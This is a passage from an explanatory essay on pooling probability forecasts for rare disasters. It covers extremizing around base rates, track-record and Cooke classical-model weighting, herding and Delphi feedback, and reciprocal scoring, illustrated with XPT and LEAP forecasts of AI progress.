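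The standard formula fails here because these forecasters hedge towards 0.1%, the probability they would have given without any evidence, rather than towards 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that an average of differing, calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate. They note that in a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% should move towards 100%, but the usual method would move it towards 0%.

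In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) say that a combined forecast extremizes the average if it is further from the base rate in the same direction. They explain that this is needed because each forecast already includes the base rate, so the average double-counts it and gives it too much weight.

If m is the average of the forecasters' log-odds and b is the log-odds of the base rate, the corrected formula is

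b + a × (m − b).

Setting b to zero, which assumes a base rate of 50%, gives the standard method. When the forecasters' evidence is independent, a should equal the number of forecasters, because their evidence should be added instead of averaged.

The table applies the formula to the panel using three reference points and two factors. The smaller factor, √3 or about 1.73, comes from a theoretical result discussed below. In the columns for the mean, m is the log-odds of the panel's mean forecast.

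| Reference point | Log-odds pool (0.17%), factor √3 | Log-odds pool, factor 2.5 | Mean (2.09%), factor √3 | Mean, factor 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0017% | 0.00001% | 0.13% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 0.048% | 0.012% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.40% | 17% | 68% |

With an extremizing factor of 2.5, changing the reference point from 50% to 0.1% multiplies the extremized log-odds pool by about 30,000, but the result is only 0.40%, still below the 1% threshold. The pool reaches that threshold at a factor of about 4.2. At a factor of 10 it equals the dissenter's 20%, which is the right answer if the other nine have only repeated the base rate.

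The mean has the opposite problem. With a base rate of 0.1% and a factor of 2.5, it rises from 2.09% to 68%, more than three times the highest forecast on the panel. The formula works as if the whole panel had found evidence of danger, when only one member had. Replacing 50% with a realistic base rate and changing nothing else could therefore turn one person's concern into a false alarm.

The base rate may also be in dispute. If it is 1%, the log-odds pool is below the reference point and extremizing lowers it, whereas if it is 0.1%, extremizing raises it. Forecasters can estimate the base rate for rain from weather records, but an event that has never happened has no such record, so choosing between 0.1% and 1% means judging the same risk that the panel is supposed to assess.

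### A theoretical factor near √3

An analyst who doesn't know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps can look for a factor that works tolerably well in every case. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, imagine an adversary who arranges the forecasters' evidence to make the pooled forecast as bad as possible. Their main restriction is roughly that each new piece of evidence adds less when more is already known. The analyst knows the base rate and moves the mean forecast away from it by a fixed factor.

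The best extremizing factor in this setting is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 as the number of forecasters grows. These values are a compromise, because the right factor is 1 if all the forecasters have the same evidence but can be as large as the number of forecasters if their evidence is independent.

Neyman and Roughgarden score a pooled forecast by how much it improves on the base rate, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the evidence would achieve. For ten forecasters, the plain mean guarantees 18% and the extremized mean guarantees 23%. These are worst-case figures, so typical results may be much better.

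The theorem concerns estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and its method adjusts the mean directly rather than its log-odds. With the 0.1% base rate as the reference point and a factor of 1.62, the method raises the panel's mean from 2.09% to 3.3%. If the reference point is 50% instead, the result is −28%, which is not a valid probability.

Sevilla, who had earlier hesitated to recommend extremizing, adapted the idea to log-odds and tentatively proposed it as a default. He was more cautious about replacing 50% with a historical base rate, mainly because he knew of little academic precedent for it. Another participant in the discussion preferred the base rate, since 50% is arbitrary too. Neyman questioned what a "prior" would mean for a panel's log-odds and said the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that panels whose members agree closely need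 less extremizing, because they probably share more evidence.

### When to move the pool back

Sometimes the average is already too far from the base rate and should be pulled back towards it, or anti-extremized. Lichtendahl and colleagues show how shared evidence can cause this. Two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. Before seeing any data, they consider every default rate equally likely, so they start at 50%. Each then looks at two past loans. The first sees two defaults and forecasts 75%, while the second sees one and forecasts 50%. The average is 62.5%.

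If the experts looked at four different loans, three of which defaulted, the right forecast is 67%. If instead one loan was in both samples, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. The experts then saw only three different loans, two of which defaulted, so the right forecast is 60% and the correction goes in the opposite direction.

By the same logic, if all ten panel members have read the same reports and the base rate is 0.1%, the analyst may need to pull the pooled forecast back towards that rate. A factor of 0.5 measured from the base rate cuts the mean from 2.09% to 0.46%, below the threshold. Shared evidence is therefore a legitimate reason to discount a high mean, provided the dissenter's 20% rests only on evidence the others have also seen.

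Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three statistical models' forecasts for about a million American home loans, 8.5% of which ended in default, and about 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were defective. Their best method extremized the average forecast in about 80% of cases and anti-extremized it in the rest. It had the best log score on both data sets, but by tiny margins. On the home loans it scored −0.2327, compared with −0.2329 for a standard extremizing method and −0.2347 for the plain mean.

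They also cite Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing does little for teams that share information well, such as superforecaster teams. Forecasters discussing Metaculus raised a similar objection. When people can see one another's forecasts, those forecasts are less independent and the case for extremizing is weaker.

Extremizing has had mixed results in recent work with AI forecasters. One common correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by a factor and may also add a constant. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), it made averaged AI forecasts as accurate as those of superforecasters. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a fixed factor of √3 made averaged AI forecasts slightly worse, raising their Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) found that its AI forecasts leaned too far towards "yes". On one set of questions,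 the best-fitting factor was 0.562, with a constant of −0.508.

That last correction would be dangerous on tail risks, because a factor below 1 measured from 50% raises almost every small probability, whether or not anyone has given a warning. If every panel member says 0.1%, the corrected forecast is 1.2%, which is enough to justify protection that nobody on the panel recommended.

### What the fitted factors are based on

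In the study of 69 geopolitical events by Satopää and colleagues, the best extremizing factor for the log-odds pool lay somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921. That uncertainty matters much more for forecasts near 0. For a pooled forecast of 30%, the range gives results from 27% down to 3.5%, so the highest is about eight times the lowest. For the panel's log-odds pool of 0.17%, it gives results from 1 in 1,600 down to 1 in 66 billion, and the highest is about 40 million times the lowest.

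Extremizing gave mixed results on Metaculus questions. In the comparison of pooling rules described earlier, extremizing the log-odds pool by a factor of 2.5 changed its Brier score by only 0.001, improving it when recent forecasts had more weight and worsening it when all forecasts counted equally. The log score got worse both times, by 0.016 and 0.021, because it penalizes confident errors more heavily.

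Sevilla tested several methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, and smaller extremizing factors did better. The results below give more weight to recent forecasts. The theoretical factor depends on the number of forecasters and is close to √3 for large groups.

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | −0.370 |
| Factor of 1.55, measured from 50% | 0.111 | −0.350 |
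| Theoretical factor, measured from 50% | 0.111 | −0.351 |
| Theoretical factor, measured from 36% | 0.106 | −0.340 |

The factor of 1.55 had an unfair advantage because Sevilla chose it to give nearly the best log score on these same questions. The theoretical factor did about as well without tuning, which is better evidence for moderate extremizing. The best result used a reference point of 36%, the share of the questions that had resolved "yes". Forecasters could not have known that exact share in advance, although it had been fairly stable over time.

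A reference point of 36% suits a mixed collection of Metaculus questions but not a rare disaster. Extremizing around it with a factor of √3 would still lower the panel's log-odds pool from 0.17% to 0.0025%. An analyst would need a base rate for comparable disasters, which the 36% figure does not help to find.

The evidence for all these factors comes mainly from ordinary questions about politics, loans, used cars and the varied topics on Metaculus. Neither the geopolitical data nor the first Metaculus test included forecasts between 0% and 1%. Analysts must also replace forecasts of 0% before converting them to log-odds, and Powell and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the replacement. None of these studies fitted a factor to events with a chance below 1%.

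The Brier score barely distinguishes between low forecasts, so adding a few rare events to the data would hardly change an extremizing factor fitted using that score. If the true chance of a disaster is 2.09% and extremizing cuts the forecast to 0.007%, the expected score worsens by about 0.0004, less than a tenth of the 0.005 improvement from moderate extremizing on the average Metaculus question. A factor can therefore improve the average score while reducing correct warnings of rare events to almost zero.

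## Weighting forecasters by their track record

Track-record weighting gives more weight to forecasters who scored well on past questions, whereas extremizing adjusts only the pooled forecast. This weighting can make a lone warning count for more if the forecaster who gives it has a strong record, or bury it if the record is weak.

Suppose one member of the panel of ten has sixteen times the weight of each of the others, roughly the gap the Good Judgment Project used between its most accurate forecaster and a typical one. If that member is among the nine who say 0.1%, the dissenter's share of the total weight falls to 4%, which is low enough to bury the warning, as in the earlier example. If that member is the dissenter, the weighted mean is 12.8%.

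### Tournament weights

Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, sets out a version of the project's method that works in five steps.

1. Change forecasts of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%, and keep only the most recent 72% of the forecasts on a question.
2. Give each person an accuracy score. On every question that has resolved, measure how many standard deviations their Brier score is above or below other people's, then average the results. Rescale these averages so that the least accurate person gets 0.1 and the most accurate gets 1.
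3. Give each person an updating score, based on how many forecasts they have made on the current question, and rescale it in the same way.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the person's weight, and take the weighted mean of the forecasts.
5. Extremize the result from 50% by a factor of 1.5.

A forecaster with the worst record and the fewest updates gets 1% of the weight of one who is best on both. If the dissenter has that minimum weight and the other nine have the maximum, the panel's weighted mean is 0.12%, and extremizing lowers it to 0.004%.

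The second step compares people on the same question, so nobody gains by choosing easy questions. But it can penalize dissenters heavily. Martin found that when early forecasts cluster around one value, their standard deviation is tiny, and the few people far from the cluster get extreme relative scores. A forecast of 20% among many of 0.1% loses only 0.04 Brier points if the event doesn't happen, yet it may be dozens of standard deviations worse than the rest. Martin capped the averaged scores at three standard deviations from the mean.

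The third step reflects how good forecasters behave on fast-moving political questions. Mellers and colleagues report that in the second year of the tournament, superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question and regular team members made 1.6. But someone who puts a rare disaster at 20% and sees no relevant news for a year has little reason to update, and this step reduces their weight for not updating.

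Martin tested the method on 694,442 forecasts from the project. The weighted and extremized mean distinguished events that happened from events that didn't better than any statistical model in the study, even though Martin had not tuned its settings to the data. The study also repeats a finding from earlier research that forecasts far from the consensus are usually worse, but that such a forecast deserves more weight if the forecaster is otherwise accurate, because it probably contains information that others lack.

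### Gains on ordinary questions

The strongest evidence for using track records is that skill persists. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the scores of the top 2% of first-year forecasters slipped back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had put those forecasters at the top. On forecasts made in a question's final week, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, compared with 0.16 for regular teams. Part of that lead may come from working together in elite teams.

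Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared crowds on the 136 questions of the tournament's last season. Crowds of superforecasters were about 21% more accurate than ordinary crowds three times their size. The plain mean of the superforecasters' forecasts had a 15% lower Brier score than the ordinary crowd's forecasts after weighting and extremizing. Choosing forecasters by their records, which gives everyone else a weight of zero, therefore helped more than elaborate weights within a mixed crowd.

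*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier comparison covering 261 events, reports that prediction-market prices beat the simple mean of people's stated forecasts. The combined forecasts beat the market prices once researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The published summary doesn't separate the effect of weighting by track record from the effects of the other two adjustments.

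Metaculus has an algorithm that weights forecasts by track record and recalibrates them. In the test of pooling rules described earlier, it had a Brier score of 0.110, while the log-odds pool, median and mean scored between 0.116 and 0.122 when recent forecasts were given more weight. The algorithm beat the median by 0.011, about twice the gap between the best and worst of those three. The comparison isn't exact, because the algorithm's score covered 722 questions and the others covered 847. The advantage also disappeared on questions from July 2018 onwards, where the algorithm scored 0.108 at resolution and the ordinary community median scored 0.107.

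A simple unweighted average of forecasts can do better than a weighted one, and this is common enough to have a name, the forecast combination puzzle. The forum essay *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* attributes this to weights estimated from past data, which are often noisy or biased.

How long a track record needs to be depends on what it is used for. Researchers from the tournament wrote in Scientific American that about twenty questions were enough to identify people whose forecasts deserved more weight. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that a person's accuracy in one season had a correlation of about 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but only about 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. A small advantage on each question adds up over a season. A lone warning is a single forecast, so the record of the person who gives it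 is weak evidence of whether it is right.

One question in the tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for such events, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer, and the question resolved "yes". The trained teams, which were usually more accurate, did worse on this question than untrained people working alone, with an average Brier score of 1.44 against 1.31.

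### Cooke's classical model

Engineers, volcanologists and public-health agencies often need probabilities from experts who have never taken part in a tournament. They use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities when data are scarce. One form, Roger Cooke's classical model, creates a track record on the spot. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the model's formulas.

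The analyst first writes test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or will know them later, and the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert usually states a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

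The calibration score measures how well the results match those percentages. If there are N questions, and s is the share of true answers that fell in a range with stated probability p, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s/p).

T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

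The table shows three experts who each answer ten questions. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of the ten true answers should fall outside their 90% ranges. The examples assume each expert's misses are split evenly between those above and below the range, and the other true answers are split evenly around the median.

| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score | Share of weight if equally informative |
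|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 89% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 11% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the analyst multiplies that score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get a weight of zero. The pooled forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the test questions.

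Calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores vary much less, so calibration largely determines the weights. Calleo examined 45 published studies with 453 experts and a median of ten test questions. About 75% of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and the method typically put almost all the weight on one or two experts.

*Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes a panel of nine participants who estimated various elderly patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Two surgical residents did well on the 14 test questions and together received 93% of the weight. Their estimates were lower than the group's, so weighting reduced the pooled risk for every patient described. The pooled estimates ran from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights, and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. The two residents may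 well have been right, but the other seven participants' higher estimates had almost no influence on the result.

On the panel of ten, a cut-off that gives the dissenter a weight of zero leaves a mean of 0.1%, whatever probability the dissenter gives. Trimming produces the same mean, but it removes people because their forecast is unusual, whereas the classical model removes them because of their answers to test questions. That is a better reason if the test questions require the same kind of skill as the forecast.

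Weights based on track record may not favour the experts who best judge tail risks. The calibration score records whether the truth was above an expert's 95% value, but not by how much. An expert who understates a once-in-a-thousand-years flood by several metres can still score perfectly if their 5%, 50% and 95% values are sound. With ten test questions per study, a well-calibrated expert should see a true value above their 95% value only once every two studies, on average.

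### Performance weights against equal weights

Early comparisons strongly favoured Cooke's method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts that it scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the researchers who made that comparison measured success with the same formula and questions they had used to set the weights, which will usually make a method look good.

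Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008. He proposed leaving out one test question at a time, recalculating the weights, and then scoring the pool on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Of two follow-ups by other researchers, one found a significant advantage across 28 studies and the other found none across 40.

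Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that testing forecasts on one left-out question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%, so the pool does badly on every toss used as a test.

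Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the pool on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. They covered 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the questions used to set them, and in 26 when scored on new ones. If the methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 26 of 33 would have a probability of about 0.001. This is good evidence of a real advantage, although a study with ten test questions leaves only two for scoring in each split.

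The advantage of performance weighting comes from narrower distributions, not better calibration. On new questions, the performance-weighted pool was about twice as informative as the equal-weighted one, but its statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. That tradeoff may suit someone who wants a precise estimate of a typical quantity, but it is worse for someone worried about extremes, because a distribution that is too narrow leaves too little probability in its tails.

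*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off, which gives low scorers no weight. In Calleo's simulations of eight-member panels, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual cut-off, most of that benefit disappeared, and the change ranged from a 6% improvement to a slight worsening. Calleo's experts and questions were artificial, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real panels.

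### When test questions share a cause

The classical model also treats test questions as independent, though they often aren't. Suppose an expert forecasts the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions, and violence rises everywhere because of a war nobody expected. All eight answers may be too low because of the same mistake.

Calleo shows that a shared cause of this kind makes well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In the most extreme simulations, 68% of well-calibrated experts had scores below 0.05, when only 5% should have. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and economic growth, the 18 to 21 test questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In the study of oil and growth, the standard method gave one of the six experts all the weight. After Calleo's correction, a second expert received 16.5%, though that result depended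 on how the analyst modelled the links between questions.

Adding more questions may not help. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number is worth no more than about 15 independent questions in Cooke's usual format.

### Why skill at tail risks takes so long to show

When events are rare, it takes many questions to detect a forecaster's skill, even if the questions are independent. Suppose two people forecast a series of unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 5%. The accurate forecaster always says 5%, and the complacent one always says 0.1%.

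When a disaster doesn't happen, the complacent forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0025. When one does, the accurate forecaster's is better by 0.0955, which cancels the complacent forecaster's gains from about 38 questions without a disaster. Until the first disaster, the complacent forecaster is ahead. The chance of no disaster in 13 questions is 0.95¹³, or 51%, so the complacent forecaster is more likely than not to lead throughout the first 13. After 20 questions, which were enough to weight forecasters usefully in the geopolitical tournament, the complacent forecaster still has a 36% chance of leading. After 100 questions, the chance is 12%.

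A general formula gives the number of questions needed to separate the two reliably. Let p be the true probability, which the accurate forecaster always reports, and q the other person's forecast. On an average question, the accurate forecaster's Brier score is better by (p − q)². The standard deviation of the difference is 2 × |p − q| × √(p(1 − p)), and the standard error of the average difference over n questions is this figure divided by √n. Setting the average difference equal to two standard errors gives

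n = 16p(1 − p) / (p − q)².

With p = 5% and q = 0.1%, n is about 317 questions. With the log score, about 136 questions are enough, because it penalizes a forecast of 0.1% much more heavily when the disaster happens. Both figures are approximate, and even with that many questions, the observed gap would be below two standard errors about half the time.

| True chance | Other person's forecast | Questions needed, Brier score | Questions needed, log score |
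|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 317 | 136 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,956 | 1,069 |
| 5% | 20% | 34 | 52 |

Judged by Brier score, a forecaster who puts a 5% risk at 20% stands out after about 34 questions, while one who puts it at 0.1% stands out only after roughly nine times as many. The Good Judgment Project's four seasons had 482 resolved questions in total, and most were not about rare events. In a short record, alarmists therefore lose weight in the aggregate long before complacent forecasters do. They often deserve to, since people who have correctly called an extreme event tend to have poor records overall, but alarmists would still lose weight sooner if both errors were equally common.

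Investors face the same problem with fund managers who sell insurance against market crashes. If a crash has a 5% chance each year, and a manager collects premiums of 2 a year and pays 60 in a crash, the strategy loses an average of 1 a year. Yet the manager has a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss. After such a decade, the manager's record looks better than that of a careful manager who refused to sell the insurance. Like the complacent forecaster, the manager makes a small gain in every quiet period and loses all of those gains in a single crash.

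Prediction markets have a milder version of this problem. Atanasov and colleagues note that one large bet can account for much of a trader's profit or loss. In their data, rankings by earnings were less stable from one season to the next than rankings by Brier score. But the top 2% of traders later did as well as other superforecasters at giving probabilities, so the luckiest bets did not dominate the rankings on ordinary political questions.

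### What the XPT found about AI forecasts

The 38 XPT questions with known outcomes allow a test of track-record weighting on AI. The superforecasters had proven records, mostly on short-range political questions, and the experts knew the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities each group gave in 2022 with later AI results.

| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
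|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Weighting the forecasts by past success on political questions would have moved the pooled forecast further from what happened. On the Olympiad question, for example, the pooled forecast is 5.5% if the two groups get equal weight and 3.6% if the superforecasters get four times as much.

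Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts did worse on some questions about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the total was 0.01 million. An organiser who weighted forecasters by overall accuracy would have given the two groups nearly equal weight and missed the experts' advantage on AI.

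Scoring forecasters separately on each subject would have shown that advantage, but four related AI questions are a very short record. The median forecast also beat individual participants by about one standard deviation, far more than any gap between the groups, so for most of the XPT's short-range questions, pooling forecasts mattered more than deciding which forecasters to trust.

The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. Like a complacent forecaster, the no-change rule scores well in any period without a disaster, and its score doesn't show how likely a disaster was.

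Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. With 38 questions, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but it gives no support for adjusting a person's estimate of catastrophic risk up or down based on their short-run accuracy.

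### AI scorecards since 2025

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since mid-2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panellist, reviewed forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

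| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most panellists | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
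| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Year when AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

The last forecast was wrong by about 28 years. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

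Forecasts of how long a task AI can handle also fell behind quickly. The research group METR estimates the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's experts expected the best figure to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd's earlier forecast of six hours by the end of the year still looked on course in October.

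Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the furthest behind, with AI experts somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. But most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on employment and economic output by this point, and in October Todd judged that this cautious forecast had been right.

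These results are a weak basis for reweighting everyone, because they contain less evidence than the number of questions suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that had begun the year before. Many of his forecasts assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, all for the same reason. A person who happened to expect the faster trend would have been closer on all three.

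The groups' relative positions can also change. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Weights based on the XPT would have favoured the experts, whose forecast was now the later one.

The XPT's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Once these questions resolve, researchers will be able to check for the first time whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views of long-term risk.

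## How dissent is lost before forecasts are pooled

Pooling rules, extremizing factors and track-record weights work only on the forecasts people submit, so they cannot recover warnings lost before submission. A forecaster may have changed their number to fit in with colleagues, protect a career or win a prize. Others leave the panel or never put a number on their concern.

### Herding towards a visible forecast

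Herding means moving a forecast towards other people's by more than their evidence justifies. Some movement is reasonable. If nine colleagues who have studied a dam put the chance of failure at 0.1%, someone who says 20% has good reason to look for a mistake. But if that person lowers their forecast and the organiser then averages all ten, the majority's opinion counts twice, in its own nine forecasts and again in the tenth. The warning can disappear even if the dissenter only partly gives in, because any forecast below 9.1% leaves the panel's mean under the 1% threshold.

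In the best-known experiment on this, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked students factual questions several times and let some of them see other people's answers between rounds (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). The answers of students who saw other answers became more alike, but their collective error didn't shrink. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of their range of answers, and they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

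For a tail risk, the narrower range matters as much as the average. If forecasts originally ran from 0.1% to 20%, a true risk of 10% was within the range, but someone who sees only 0.1% to 5% may well rule it out. Greater confidence among the forecasters makes this worse, because agreement among confident people looks like independent confirmation.

Other evidence is more favorable to social influence. In the IARPA tournaments, for example, seeing the crowd's forecasts improved accuracy. This helps when the crowd is roughly right, as it is on most ordinary questions, but it can still do harm on the few where a dissenter knew better.

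### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method is designed to keep the benefits of contact between experts while reducing the pressure to conform. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes its main features. Experts answer private questionnaires, so nobody knows who said what. The organiser reports the group's answers back to them, they revise their own, and after one or more rounds the organiser takes a mean or median. The feedback can be a summary statistic, the individual estimates or the experts' arguments.

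A lone dissenter's influence depends heavily on what feedback the organiser gives the panel. If the organiser reports only the median, the nine panel members at 0.1% see their own number and have no reason to reconsider, while the dissenter sees a figure 200 times lower than theirs. Reporting the mean of 2.09% would show the nine that somebody disagrees strongly, and circulating arguments would also let them find out why.

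Small concessions add up over several rounds. If the dissenter moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the median each time, measured in log-odds, the 20% forecast becomes 12.6% after one revision and 8.1% after two. The panel's mean is then 0.9%, too low to serve as a warning.

Defenders of Delphi expect people who know little to change their answers most and people who know more to hold firm, which would pull the group towards the truth. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* reports a 2005 finding by Rowe, Wright and McColl that answers were more accurate after feedback, whether statistics or arguments, than without it. The paper therefore describes the result of Lorenz and colleagues as surprising.

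An average gain in accuracy doesn't show why people revised. When most of a panel is close to the right answer, anyone who moves towards the majority usually moves towards the truth as well. To separate the two, an experiment has to look at questions where a minority was right, and check whether its members kept their forecasts and whether anyone joined them. The defence also assumes that people who know more are more confident, but an expert with good evidence may still be cautious.

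### Careers and contests

Anonymity is rare outside formal procedures, and named forecasters have reputations to protect, so a warning that would benefit the public can be too risky for the forecaster to give. Let F be the harm to the forecaster from a false alarm, and G the benefit to the forecaster of a correct warning compared with missing the disaster along with everyone else. If the forecaster believes the probability of disaster is p, a warning is worth the personal risk only when p × G exceeds (1 − p) × F. At 20%, G must be more than four times F. At 1%, the panel's threshold for protection, G must be more than 99 times F.

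In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published an economic model of why agreement is so safe for forecasters. In the model, able forecasters tend to see the same truth, while poor ones make unrelated mistakes, so an employer who sees two people agree has some reason to think both are able. A forecaster with contrary private evidence may then do best to ignore it, because agreeing makes them look able and they share the blame if the forecast is wrong.

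Harrison Hong and colleagues found in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. Owen Lamont found in 2002 that American economic forecasters made more radical forecasts as they became older and better established, but that those forecasts were also less accurate.

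Publicity and prizes can instead push people to exaggerate their dissent. Suppose 100 people compete for one prize, awarded for the best score on a single disaster question, and 99 of them enter 0.1%, the lowest forecast the rules allow. If the last person does the same, everyone ties and each can expect 1% of the prize. Any higher forecast wins the whole prize if the disaster happens, so a person who believes the risk is above 1% does better by entering one. If several people reason this way, only the highest forecast wins if the disaster happens, and someone who believes the risk is 2% may do best by entering 99.9%.

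Forecasters therefore withhold real warnings when false alarms would hurt their careers, and exaggerate warnings when competing in winner-takes-all contests. Either way, the number they give no longer reflects what they believe. The studies of analysts and economists concern forecasts of earnings and economic growth, so they show that these pressures exist, but not how strongly they affect forecasts of rare disasters.

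### How reciprocal scoring works

Ordinary scoring rules reward honesty only if someone eventually learns the outcome. For risks decades away, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts.

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records.
2. Divide them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other.
3. Let each team share evidence and argue internally, then have every member submit a forecast.
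4. Calculate each team's median.
5. Pay each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median, with more money for a smaller distance.

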